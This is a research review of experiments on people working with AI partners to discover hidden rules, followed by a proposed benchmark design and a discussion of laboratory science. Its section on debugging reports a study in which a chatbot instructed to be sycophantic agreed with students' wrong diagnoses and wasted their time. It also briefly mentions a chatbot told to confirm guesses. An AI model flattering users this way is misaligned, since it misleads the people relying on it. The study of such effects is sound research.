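Hardly anyone has studied rule discovery with an AI partner that proposes ideas while a program provides the answers. The experiment by Batista and Griffiths appears to be the only one in which a person and an AI system worked on the same hidden rule together, and there the AI supplied the examples. Samiei and colleagues gave people and language models the same nexiom problems, but had them work separately.

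The people and AI agents in *Playing ZendoWorld* didn't play together either, though some of the games would have suited a partnership. On two of the six games that people played, five out of ten people found the rule, but the purpose-built agent was the only AI agent that did. An ordinary agent would therefore add nothing to a nominal pair on those two games, so any improvement from playing together would have to come from the interaction.

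For now, the evidence comes from related tasks. In these, the AI contributes anything from advice on method to the complete answer.

### Coaching the method

The forerunners of today's AI partners were computer coaches for students. Shute (1991), in *Meta-Evaluation of Four Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, reviews the results of Smithtown, a simulated economy that Shute built with Robert Glaser. Students ran experiments in it to find the laws of supply and demand. The program coached general skills such as testing hypotheses but did not teach economics directly. Students who spent about five hours with it still improved their scores on an economics test by 25 percentage points, compared with 26 points for students who spent 11 hours in an introductory economics class. Both groups did significantly better than a control group.

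It is hard to say how much of this was due to the coach, because no group used the simulation without it and Shute doesn't mention assigning students at random. The coach also seldom intervened, since it did so only after a student had made a fixed number of errors. Differences in how students generated and tested hypotheses accounted for 42% of the variation in how well they learned, compared with 1% for general intelligence. Shute suggests that such behaviour can be taught, but students who understood the economy sooner may also have found it easier to think of good hypotheses.

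*Incorporating Scaffolding and Tutor Context into Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Sao Pedro, Baker and Gobert, 2013) came closer to testing the coach itself. In it, 299 eighth-graders used Inq-ITS, a set of simulated science experiments, to find out what affects the melting and boiling of ice. Students built a hypothesis from menus, for example that a smaller container makes the ice melt more slowly. They then ran the simulation and decided whether their data supported the hypothesis.

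The researchers randomly assigned some students a data-collection coach, a cartoon dinosaur named Rex. Rex coached them in designing controlled experiments and in collecting data that could support or refute the stated hypothesis. When students made a mistake, Rex first gave them a reminder. If they continued to make mistakes, Rex told them exactly which variable to change and to leave the others alone. None of this advice depended on facts about ice, so an AI partner could offer the same kind of help without information about the hidden rule.

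Sao Pedro and colleagues then estimated how likely a student who lacked a skill was to acquire it from one activity to the next:

| Skill | With help from Rex | Without help |
|---|---|---|
| Designing controlled experiments | 64% | 19% |
| Testing the stated hypothesis | 82% | 16% |

If these estimates are right, a student has a 57% chance of learning to design controlled experiments in four activities without help (1 − 0.81⁴), still less than in one activity with help. But despite the study's random assignment, this comparison is not randomized. It is between activities in which Rex stepped in and activities in which it didn't, and Rex stepped in only when a student was doing badly. The paper does not directly compare students who had Rex available with those who did not.

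Two weeks later, all the students investigated the energy of a falling ball without help collecting data. The estimated probability that a student had each skill fell by only 3% or 4% with the change of topic, and more than 85% of students showed each skill at their first attempt. The skills seem to have transferred, although the new activities had much the same layout as the old ones. The task is fairly close to rule discovery, since students ran experiments on a system whose laws the designers knew. However, the researchers scored how students collected data, not whether they reached the right conclusion, so we can't tell from this study whether coaching raised the discovery rate.

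### Passing guesses along a chain

An AI partner can also suggest ideas for others to build on. Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, studied this with a game in which players looked for a hidden word, such as "compass". After each guess, a program scored how close the guess was in meaning to the hidden word. The exact word would score about 202, but players didn't know the maximum, so they couldn't be sure when they had finished.

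Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and the best guess so far carried over to the next round. In some games a different person played each round, and in others one person played all ten. In a third set, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash played every round. In mixed games, each round went at random to a person or to Gemini, and people did not know that some guesses came from an AI. The study had 503 human participants.

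Mixed groups had the highest average score and Gemini alone had the lowest of these four. Li and colleagues also tried GPT-5.1, both alone and in alternation with Gemini:

| Players | Average best score in a round | Share of guesses in a game that were different words |
|---|---|---|
| People and Gemini | 87.8 | 58% |
| Gemini and GPT-5.1 | 72.8 | 37% |
| Gemini | 65.3 | 37% |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.1 | 29% |

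Gemini kept too close to the best guess it had received. When the word was "compass", for example, its guesses clustered around groups of words such as musical instruments. People tended to try something different when the best score was low and to stay close when it was high, but Gemini on its own stayed close in 99% of rounds, whatever the score. Neither making its output more random nor letting the AI players pass on longer advice helped. Variety is not enough by itself, though, since people who played all ten rounds alone used the most varied words (86%) but scored lower than chains of different people.

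The mixed groups' lead over both people and Gemini counts as synergy, and it appeared mostly in Gemini's rounds. Gemini scored much higher per round in mixed games than it did alone, while people scored about the same as in all-human chains. It seems people found promising areas and Gemini searched them efficiently. Mixing two language models improved scores about a third as much as mixing Gemini with people, which fits Miwa's finding that partners who search differently gain more from sharing results.

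The mixed groups' advantage was mainly speed. All-human chains caught up in the last two rounds, but groups that improve early do better on the average over all ten rounds. Li and colleagues also had no nominal baseline, such as the better of a human group and an AI group with half the guesses each. They assigned the rounds of mixed games at random, but don't say whether they assigned people to the kinds of group at random.

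Like rule-discovery tasks, the hidden-word game has a known answer and gives accurate feedback. But each guess in the game is both the hypothesis and the test, and a low score shows immediately that the guess is far off. In the 2-4-6 task, by contrast, a wrong hypothesis can pass many tests. The study is therefore better evidence about where ideas come from than about how well people and AI systems test them.

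### Agreeing with the wrong diagnosis

Debugging a program resembles hypothesis testing, because one has to guess the cause, change something and see whether the program improves. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to repair two machine-learning programs, one that predicted who had a high income and another that predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four faults in each. Students first wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to work on the program with a chatbot.

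Every student used two chatbots based on GPT-4.1, one for each program, in a balanced order. A separate model, which had the list of faults and solutions, worked out what the student misunderstood and passed this on to the chatbot. One chatbot had instructions to be sycophantic and the other had no extra instructions. When a student suspected the wrong fault, the sycophantic chatbot tended to agree, while the other tended to correct the mistake.

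With the second chatbot, students on average closed 49% of the gap between the faulty program's score and that of a fully repaired one. With the sycophantic chatbot they closed 5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from leaving the program as it was. Students asked questions based on misconceptions at similar rates in both conditions, and also relied on the chatbot's advice at similar rates. But they spent 47% of their working time following unhelpful advice from the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% for the other.

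One student, for example, asked the sycophantic chatbot about a fault that wasn't there, received code to fix it, and spent several exchanges trying to get that code to run. The student said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". A chatbot that disagrees doesn't always correct the mistake either. Another student was sure that a program with only six input features could not be overfitting (matching its training data too closely). The chatbot explained that it was overfitting, but the student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot as unreliable.

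This experiment is closer to real research than the one by Batista and Griffiths in that the environment was separate from the AI partner. Students could run the program after every change and see its true performance, whatever the chatbot had told them. They could therefore have corrected the sycophantic chatbot's influence, but most did not manage it in the time they had. They may have found the results hard to interpret, because they were novices and the program reported several measures of performance without indicating which mattered most.

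Since nobody worked without a chatbot, we don't know whether the sycophantic one made students do worse or just failed to help. A model that had the solutions also gave the other chatbot a description of each student's misconceptions. An ordinary chatbot would have to identify these unaided, so making it less agreeable would probably help less than the 44-point difference suggests.

Students also rated 12 statements about each program as true or false, with a confidence level, before and after using the chatbot. Compared with the sycophantic chatbot, the corrective one shifted their confidence toward the correct answers but did not significantly change how many statements they got right. Sycophancy did less harm to confidence among students who used chatbots often. This agrees with Conlon and Schwardmann's argument that experienced users expect flattery and allow for it, but 24 people are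 too few to confirm it.

Only seven of the 24 students described a difference between the chatbots that related to sycophancy. Students rated the two as about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and some blamed how they had phrased their questions. One thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because the questions hadn't been open-ended enough.

### Recommending an answer or only laying out the evidence

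When a person already has a hypothesis and must decide whether to accept it, an AI partner could recommend an answer, or it could help the person examine the evidence and leave the decision to them. Benk and Miller (2026) compared these approaches in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, using a word puzzle. People saw 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. Some themes were present, and others only seemed to be because of misleading words.

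Benk and Miller randomly assigned people to five groups and analysed the results of 290 participants. One group had no AI. Three groups received a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group could explore the evidence and its uncertainties but got no recommendation. The AI output was prepared in advance with GPT-4 and was right 70% of the time. Everyone did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without.

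To see how people reached their decisions, Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell true from false from the willingness to say yes. Let H be the share of real themes that someone accepts and F the share of false themes that they accept. The function Z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero and smaller shares below it. Sensitivity and criterion are then

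d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)].

A higher d′ means the person is better at telling real themes from false ones. A higher c means the person needs more evidence before accepting a theme, and a c of zero means the person has no bias toward accepting or rejecting themes.

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity, but their criterion differed. It was about 1.16 for people without AI, which is very cautious. A recommendation lowered it by 0.19, a recommendation with the exploration tool by 0.21, and a recommendation with an explanation by 0.34. Without a recommendation, the reduction was 0.09, which was not statistically significant. Knowing more about the subject increased people's sensitivity but had no effect on their criterion.

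For example, someone with a sensitivity of 1 and a criterion of 1.16 accepts 25% of real themes and 5% of false ones. Lowering the criterion by 0.34 raises these figures to 37% and 9%.

The shift that Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias" isn't necessarily bad. People without AI were rejecting most of the real themes. If half the themes in the example are real, the lower criterion raises accuracy from 60% to 64%. Whether the shift is desirable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A forensic analyst who accepts a false match may accuse an innocent person, while a scientist who tests a doubtful hypothesis may waste only an afternoon's work.

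The evidence that withholding the recommendation protects people is also weaker than it looks. The reductions with a plain recommendation and with none differ by only 0.10, and each has a standard error of 0.06, so the difference could easily be chance. The contrast with the explained recommendation is much clearer. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those with a plain recommendation, which would leave less time for tests in a timed rule-discovery session.

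The experiment covers only the last of Dunbar and Klahr's three processes, evaluating the evidence. Participants didn't think of the theme themselves and couldn't run tests. The corresponding step in the 2-4-6 task is deciding to announce a rule, which most of Wason's students did too early. An experimenter could measure the criterion in that task by showing people a record of tests and asking them to accept or reject several candidate rules, some correct and some incorrect.

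### What people can do after the AI is gone

A partner might help people find one rule but leave them less able to find the next. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, looked for such an effect in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some people practised with GPT-5 available and others without it. GPT-5 had the solution to every problem, so people could get it by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

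People with the assistant did better than the others while they had it, but worse afterwards:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fractions experiment | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Second fractions experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

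All these differences are statistically significant except the one for skipping in the second experiment. The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the assistant could pass this check by copying its answers, so the exclusions removed a quarter of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it. The second experiment instead screened people with a test before practice, and the difference in problems solved fell from 16 points to 6.

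People without the assistant had practised more, because they had spent the practice phase solving problems unaided. The results therefore don't necessarily mean that the others lost an ability. Skipping may partly reflect annoyance at losing the assistant. The final problems came immediately after the practice phase, so we don't know how long either effect lasts.

In the second experiment, people also reported how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while the 27% who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. But people chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so some of this gap could reflect differences in ability or motivation rather than the effect of hints. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used the assistant at all, solved 89%, compared with 77% for the people who never had it. Neither group had any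 help from AI, so the people who ignored the assistant were probably more able or more motivated to begin with.

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, randomised how much help the AI gave but let people decide when to ask for it. The 132 people in the analysis used logical clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without AI, then alone for another eight. On request, the AI revealed the correct positions of one object or three, picked at random. A solved puzzle earned one point, minus a fifth of a point for each request.

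During the middle phase, when they had AI help, people who could see three positions did better than people who had no AI. Afterwards, the two groups did about equally well on average. People who could see only one position did no better than the group without AI while they had the help, and somewhat worse afterwards, though the evidence for the later difference is weak (p = .08). Sometimes they could already work out the revealed position from the clues. Wu and colleagues suspect that such help interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier. An AI partner that suggests uninformative tests might do the same.

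The comparison between heavy and light users is not randomised. Wu and colleagues matched 24 people who asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles with people who never asked but had been about as fast and accurate in the first eight minutes. In the last phase, the heavy users placed an average of 4.15 objects correctly and took 116 seconds per puzzle, while their matches placed 4.99 in 78 seconds. Lighter users did about as well as their own matches. Heavy use may have hindered learning, but people who were getting tired or confused would also have asked for more help and then done worse. Matching on early performance can't rule that out.

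The help also affected stronger and weaker solvers differently. Once people no longer had the AI that revealed three positions, those with above-average starting scores placed 5.19 objects correctly per minute and the rest placed 2.63. Among people who never had AI, the figures were 4.82 and 3.36. The weaker solvers had asked for help sooner and more often, and they were more likely to believe they had found a strategy.

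Fractions and reading comprehension have little in common with rule discovery, because people apply methods they already know. The ordering puzzles are a little closer. Some objects had marks that hinted at their position, such as a horizontal line on objects likely to come fourth, so people could learn a pattern that helped with later puzzles. Someone who asks the AI for positions has less reason to look for that pattern.

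In a series of rule-discovery tasks, knowing the last rule doesn't help people find the next one, so only a way of searching can carry over. The students in Inq-ITS apparently kept the habits that Rex coached, while people who had been able to get answers from GPT-5 did worse without it. These studies differ too much to compare directly. An experimenter could compare the two kinds of help by randomly assigning people to a partner that coaches their tests or one that tells them the rule, then giving everyone a new rule to find alone.

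## How to build a fair benchmark

No published experiment seems to compare people who look for a rule on their own, with an AI partner, and with a human partner, while a program answers everyone's tests. The design below is a proposal for one. Some parts come from studies that worked, and others are included because leaving them out made the results of earlier studies hard to interpret.

### Five conditions and one environment

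The hidden rule concerns three whole numbers from 1 to 10. Participants see one triple that fits and can test up to 20 more in 30 minutes. Before each test, they write down the rule they think most likely and how sure they are of it. A program answers "fits" or "does not fit" and never comments on the written rules. At the end, it asks for one final answer. Chance decides which condition a participant gets:

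| Condition | Who picks the tests and gives the answer | What the partner does |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | The person | There is no partner |
| AI alone | The AI system | There is no partner |
| Person with AI | The person | Suggests rules, tests, interpretations and objections |
| Person with a human partner | One of two people, chosen by lot | The same, through the same chat window |
| Person with a placebo partner | The person | Takes up as much time and talk, but adds no ideas |

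No partner should know the rule, although the chatbot in Batista and Griffiths's experiment did. Partners should see only the tests and answers that the person sees. The AI system that works alone should be the same model as the AI partner, with the same settings and memory.

Using human partners takes some organising. In *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (2026), researchers paired people at random within each online session. Anyone left over worked with a chatbot, and the researchers discarded that person's data. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people played a communication game with either a person or an AI system. Those with an AI partner first waited for a random time, as if the program were finding them a match, and the instructions used only the word "partner".

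The neutral word is worth copying, because people may behave differently when they think an AI is helping. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students used an ordinary computer mouse and were sometimes told that AI was improving it. They expected to do better with the "AI" mouse but were no faster or more accurate, though some earlier studies found that people reacted faster when they believed AI was helping. However, people who use AI regularly may discount its flattery when they know they are talking to an AI, so a second round of the experiment should tell people who or what their partner is.

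The placebo partner is the hardest to design. It can't ask "What makes you think so?", because asking for evidence may be part of how the AI partner helps. It could repeat the last test and its answer, then ask the person to type what they will do next. Its messages should match the AI partner's in number, length and delay. If 30% of people find the rule alone, 38% with the placebo and 65% with the AI, then company, pauses and putting thoughts into words account for 8 points and the AI's ideas for the other 27. People working alone should have the same screen, with a notepad where the chat would be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a placeholder of this kind, so that researchers don't mistake the effect of a better interface for the effect of the partner.

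### Augmentation, synergy and the nominal pair

Let h be the discovery rate of people alone, a that of the AI alone, and t that of people with the AI. There is augmentation if t is greater than h. There is synergy if t is greater than both h and a. A person and an AI system who work separately, as a nominal pair, have a discovery rate of

1 − (1 − h)(1 − a).

Suppose that h is 30%, a is 60% and t is 65%. The AI has raised people's discovery rate by 35 points, and the team beats the AI alone by 5 points, so the result shows both augmentation and synergy. But the nominal pair reaches 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 72%. Separate work could therefore add 12 points to the AI's own score, while the team added 5.

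The 72% figure holds only if someone can recognise the right answer. If the person and the AI tossed a coin to choose between their answers, they would succeed only 45% of the time. But the right answer is easy to recognise in a rule-discovery task. If one answer is right and the other wrong, they disagree about at least one triple. Testing that triple will refute the wrong answer, provided the environment's feedback is always accurate. So the nominal pair is a practical alternative to teamwork, and the team in the example would have done better to work separately and then test one such triple.

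The nominal pair uses twice as many tests as the team, 20 per person. Because everyone writes down a rule before each test, the experimenter can also check who had the right rule after ten tests each. The pair then has the same total number of tests as the team, although people who expect 20 tests may start more slowly.

As with human pairs, the experimenter should calculate the nominal pair's rate one rule at a time. A person and an AI system with the same average rates make a much better pair if they do badly on different rules:

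| | Rule A | Rule B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Both do badly on the same rule* | | | |
| Person | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| AI | 100% | 20% | 60% |
| Nominal pair | 100% | 28% | 64% |
| *Each does badly on a different rule* | | | |
| Person | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| AI | 100% | 20% | 60% |
| Nominal pair | 100% | 60% | 80% |

A team at 65% would slightly beat the first nominal pair and fall far short of the second.

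*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) shows that synergy depends on each side correcting the other's errors. If the person alone succeeds on 30% of problems (h), the AI alone succeeds on 60% (a), and their errors are independent, then both succeed on 18% of problems, only the person on 12%, only the AI on 42%, and neither on 28%. A team that keeps three quarters of the person-only successes (9 points) will still do worse than the AI alone if it loses more than 9 of the 42 AI-only points. If the AI's success rate is 90%, the person can add at most 3 points, while the team can lose up to 63. The paper also describes a "dominance trap" in clinical cases, in which a much stronger AI makes people less likely to correct it.

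Their model concerns yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient has a disease. In rule discovery, a team can also find a rule that neither member would have found alone, which is the only way it can beat the nominal pair. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* offers some evidence that this happens. On questions that both the person and the AI would probably have got wrong, teams scored 4.6 points higher than they would have by always relying on whichever was more accurate on that question. People who were especially good at working with AI beat the nominal pair on these questions by 7 points, though the uncertainty range for that estimate runs from almost zero to 13.5 points.

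### What earlier comparisons found

Many studies measure only how well people perform alone (h) and with an AI partner (t). *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) points out that comparing these scores can't distinguish people who reason better with AI from people who copy its answers.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known attempt to collect studies that also measured how well the AI did alone. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the team beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the team fell short of the AI alone by 0.54.

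In one of these experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identified 81% of bird pictures correctly on their own and 90% with the AI. When they judged whether hotel reviews were real or fake, they were right only 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI scored alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

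Most of those systems were not generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) reports a new analysis of 420 papers on generative AI, in which AI agents found the studies and extracted the results. The pattern was much the same: teams scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than the better of the person or the AI alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results include the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

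People working with an AI can do better than either does alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managing a simulated stock of goods with a language model scored 0.534 on average, compared with 0.484 for whichever did better alone, the people or the model. Every method faced the same sequence of customer demand, so luck with the orders can't explain the difference. A rule-discovery benchmark should likewise use the same rules and opening triples in every condition.

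An AI partner's solo score is also a poor guide to how useful it will be. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly alone, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered 39%. When people worked with them, the 32-point gap shrank to about six points. The people who did best alone were not always the ones who did best with AI. A benchmark of partnership could therefore rank AI systems quite differently from a benchmark of solo performance.

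### What to measure

The main measure is the discovery rate, based on the final answer. The experimenter should commit to it in advance, since a study with a dozen measures will usually find a difference on one of them. The other measures help explain the result. *Puzzles to Paradigms* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how people and AI agents work together in science, argues that task scores alone miss failures such as an agent getting a good result after departing from the agreed procedure.

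**Tests and time to the correct rule.** Averaging the number of tests or the time over only the successful sessions can make a partner that usually fails look fast. *Failing to Falsify* reports the average number of turns that models took in the games they solved. GPT-4o solved only 11% of its games, and its average is zero because it solved each of those at its first guess. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 73% and took 11 turns on average, so it looks much slower.

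Experimenters should treat unsolved sessions as censored, which means recording that the rule would have taken more than 20 tests. They can then plot the share of people who still lack the rule after each test. Suppose one person out of ten in one group finds the rule, after two tests, and seven out of ten in another group find it, after 12 tests each. Counting only the successes makes the first group look six times as fast. If every unsolved session counts as 20 tests, the first group averages 18.2 tests and the second averages 14.4, so the second group does better. People who give up after five tests should also count as unsolved at 20, because they were probably not about to succeed.

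**Variety of hypotheses.** Wason's students often reworded a rejected rule and thought it was a new one. With only 1,000 possible triples, a program can compare two rules on every triple and count them as one if the results are always the same.

**Ratio of negative to positive tests.** *Failing to Falsify* used a language model to turn each guess into a short program, then ran the program to check whether the next test fit the guess. The same method would work for people's written rules. A benchmark needs to report the ratio separately for guesses that are too narrow and guesses that are too broad, because negative tests can refute only the narrow ones.

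**Quality of the tests.** The experimenter can measure how informative people's tests are separately from how well they interpret the answers. *WhatWorkedBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents choose which measurements to take of a computer program's performance with various options switched on or off. It then applied the same statistical method to each agent's measurements, so any difference in the results came from the choice of measurements. In rule discovery, a program could count how many rules in a large collection still fit the answers to each session's tests. If an average of three rules still fit when people work with the AI and ten when they work alone, the AI has improved their tests, whether or not they drew the right conclusion.

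**Calibration of confidence.** People are well calibrated if they are right about 90% of the time when they say they are 90% sure. A simple score is the squared difference between confidence and the outcome, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong, so lower scores are better. Someone who is 90% sure of a wrong rule scores 0.81, while someone who is 50% sure scores 0.25 whether the rule is right or wrong. Batista and Griffiths measured the change in confidence, which doesn't show whether the confidence was justified.

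In a follow-up after the main session, everyone works alone on a new rule, with the same limits. This would show whether the partner taught people a better way to search or left them less able to manage without it. A second follow-up a week later would show whether the effect lasts.

### How many people it takes

To compare two discovery rates p and q, with m as their average, an experimenter who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the two-sided 5% level needs about

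[1.96 √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² / (p − q)²

sessions in each group. The first two rows of the table use discovery rates from Batista and Griffiths. The last column uses a stricter level of 0.5%, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims about AI.

| Discovery rates to tell apart | Sessions per group, 5% level | Sessions per group, 0.5% level |
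|---|---|---|
| 14% and 29.5% | 110 | 187 |
| 8.4% and 14.1% | 480 | 817 |
| 30% and 65% | 31 | 53 |

The second row compares a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses with one told to contradict them. With about 100 people in each group, Batista and Griffiths had only about a one in four chance of detecting a difference of that size, so their failure to find one is weak evidence that there is none.

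Of the four conditions that involve people, the one with a human partner takes two participants per session and the other three take one each, so one session of each takes five participants. That comes to 550 participants for 110 sessions per condition, or 2,400 for 480.

Establishing synergy takes many more participants than establishing augmentation. In the example, 31 people per group are enough to show that a team at 65% beats people at 30%. Showing that the team also beats an AI system at 60% takes about 740 people working with the AI, even if the AI's solo rate is known almost exactly from thousands of runs. Giving each person four rules would reduce this to about 300 people, if the correlation between one person's results on different rules is 0.2. Each person would have to do all four rules with the AI before the unaided follow-up.

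The benchmark also needs many rules, perhaps 40, because with only a few, a team might beat the AI just because of which rules the experimenter picked. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* reanalysed an older study in which people with AI advice had beaten both people alone and AI alone on three tasks. When the researchers treated the questions as a sample of those the study might have asked, the advantage held for two tasks but not for the third, which tested logical reasoning.

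### Hazards and remedies

The 2-4-6 task is famous, so an AI system may recognise it and recall the answer. Experimenters should therefore generate new rules and keep them private. *Playing ZendoWorld* drew its rules from a grammar, a set of building blocks such as colours, shapes, "exactly one" and "more than", which a program can combine into a very large number of rules. Experimenters can then compare the AI's success on the famous rule with its success on new rules that are just as broad. A much higher success rate on the famous rule would suggest recall. Human participants may also have read about the task, and they can easily open a chatbot in another window. The experiment software should record when they leave the page, and experimenters should ask them afterwards whether they already knew the task or used a chatbot.

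Many number rules will be too easy for a leading AI system. If people succeed 30% of the time and the AI 95%, the nominal pair reaches only 96.5%, which leaves almost no room for a partnership to improve on it. A pilot study should therefore select rules that the AI solves between about 30% and 70% of the time and that some people can solve too. The experimenter must measure the AI's rate again with new runs, because some rules will have looked hard only because the AI was unlucky in the pilot. If no number rules are hard enough, the experiment needs a richer microworld. A weaker AI system would also leave more room for improvement, but the experiment would be less informative about the partners people use.

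Batista and Griffiths scored answers with a small language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. This is convenient, but when few people find the rule, even a slightly lenient judge inflates the success rate. If 6% of people find the rule and the judge accepts one in 20 wrong answers, the reported rate is almost 11%. With number triples, the experimenter can avoid this problem by asking people to build their final rule from menus, so that a program can compare it with the hidden rule on all 1,000 triples. If people answer in their own words, two human scorers who don't know which condition each person was in should translate the answers into menu form. Classifying new triples can't replace stating the rule, because some agents in *Playing ZendoWorld* classified scenes well but seldom found the rule.

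Drop-out distorts a comparison most when it differs between conditions. In Batista and Griffiths's experiment, people who saw random sequences were the most likely to leave without giving a final confidence rating, and those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses were the least likely. People may well leave when they are frustrated, in which case those who stay will have a higher discovery rate than the whole group. Suppose that 100 people start, 84 finish and 25 find the rule. The discovery rate is 30% among those who finished but 25% among those who started. The main result should be the rate among everyone who started, with each person counted in the condition they were randomly assigned to. This rate counts the 16 people who left as failures, but if all of them would have found the rule, it would have been 41%. The experimenter should therefore also check the worst case for the leading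 condition, in which everyone who left it would have failed and everyone who left the other condition would have succeeded. If it still leads, drop-out can't explain its lead.

Dropout is especially damaging with human pairs, because one person leaving spoils the session for both. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, 59 participants failed to complete the experiment, some because their partner had disconnected. A benchmark should let a person whose partner leaves continue alone, and still count them in the human-partner condition.

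Finally, the results may apply to only one version of one model. Companies sometimes update a model without announcing it, so the experimenter should use a fixed version, finish quickly, and save every prompt, setting and message. Including two or three quite different models would show whether a result depends on a particular one. Holding back half the rules would let later researchers test new models on problems that have never been public. Those researchers should also recruit a new group of people to work alone each time, because people's experience with AI is changing too.

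## Would the results hold in real research

Suppose an experiment finds that 30% of people discover the rule alone and 65% discover it with an AI partner. A laboratory thinking of using the partner would want to know whether it would help scientists in the same way, and by as much. Like the people in the experiment, scientists might get stuck on hypotheses that are too narrow, for example, and the partner might help by suggesting cases they wouldn't have tried.

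The mechanism by which a partner helps can carry over to real research even if the size of the benefit does not. Suppose that 70 out of 100 people fail to find the rule alone, all because they test too narrowly, and that a partner helps half of them find it, which gives the 35 points. Now suppose that 70 out of 100 research projects also fail, but only ten because of narrow testing. The rest fail because a sample was contaminated, the money ran out or there was nothing to find. A partner that prevents half of those ten failures adds only 5 points, although it works exactly as before. We can therefore learn about the mechanism by watching scientists reason, but the size of the benefit depends on how often each cause of failure occurs.

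### What Dunbar saw in four laboratories

The students in Dunbar's simulated genetics laboratory were beginners. *How scientists think* describes the year he spent with professionals in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. He found that many new ideas arose at the weekly laboratory meeting, where scientists reason aloud without being prompted by a researcher. He recorded the meetings, interviewed the presenters about their hypotheses before and after, and followed 19 projects.

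The recordings were essential. After one meeting produced a new account of an autoimmune disease, Dunbar asked the scientist who had presented the work how the discovery came about, repeating the question at one week, one month, three months and nine months. The scientist never recalled the analogies people had used, or that colleagues had supplied parts of the reasoning. Scientists who fill in a survey about how an AI system helped them may forget just as much, so researchers studying that help should save the conversations.

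Dunbar and Lisa Baker studied how scientists responded to unexpected results at four meetings of one laboratory. The experiments had 70 conditions. Results were expected in 22 conditions and unexpected in 18, and the scientists had made no prediction for the other 30. The expected results prompted 23 exchanges between the presenter and the group, about one each, while the unexpected results prompted 176, about ten each. Presenters seldom tried to explain away an unexpected result. Ten of the 18 unexpected results contradicted the hypothesis, and eight of those ten led to new hypotheses.

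These scientists look very different from Wason's students, but Dunbar recorded how people reacted to results, while Wason recorded which tests people chose. The students who explored Mynatt and colleagues' artificial universe also accepted clear contradictions but had trouble finding them. Dunbar's biologists may also have run mostly positive tests, but results contradicted the hypothesis for 10 of their 40 predictions, whereas in Wason's task a positive test of "add two each time" never contradicts it. Klayman and Ha's analysis can explain the results in both settings without assuming that scientists reason better than students.

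The laboratory was also unusual. Dunbar and Baker chose it because it had many expected and unexpected findings to study, and its head had more than 300 publications. Less successful laboratories may handle unexpected findings worse.

Even these scientists ignored some surprising results early in a project, when the results contradicted only an auxiliary hypothesis they had adopted to get the experiment to work. Dunbar points out that participants in psychology experiments are in a similar position, since they have just started and have little invested in their ideas. Findings from rule-discovery tasks should therefore transfer best to the first weeks of a project. Scientists would probably also be least likely then to object if an AI partner dismissed an odd result as a technical fault.

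Dunbar's records of 16 meetings, four per laboratory, show that when scientists used an analogy to form a hypothesis, it was usually to another organism. Of the 99 analogies they used, 40 were to the same organism, 57 to another organism and two to something outside biology, both of which served only to explain a point. Scientists found 31 of the 57 through homology, by searching a database for a gene with a similar sequence and supposing that it had a similar function.

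There is no such stock of solved cases for number triples. In biology, an AI partner might be most useful for finding the one earlier case that matters. A benchmark built on number rules would not measure that ability, so its scores could understate how useful the partner is.

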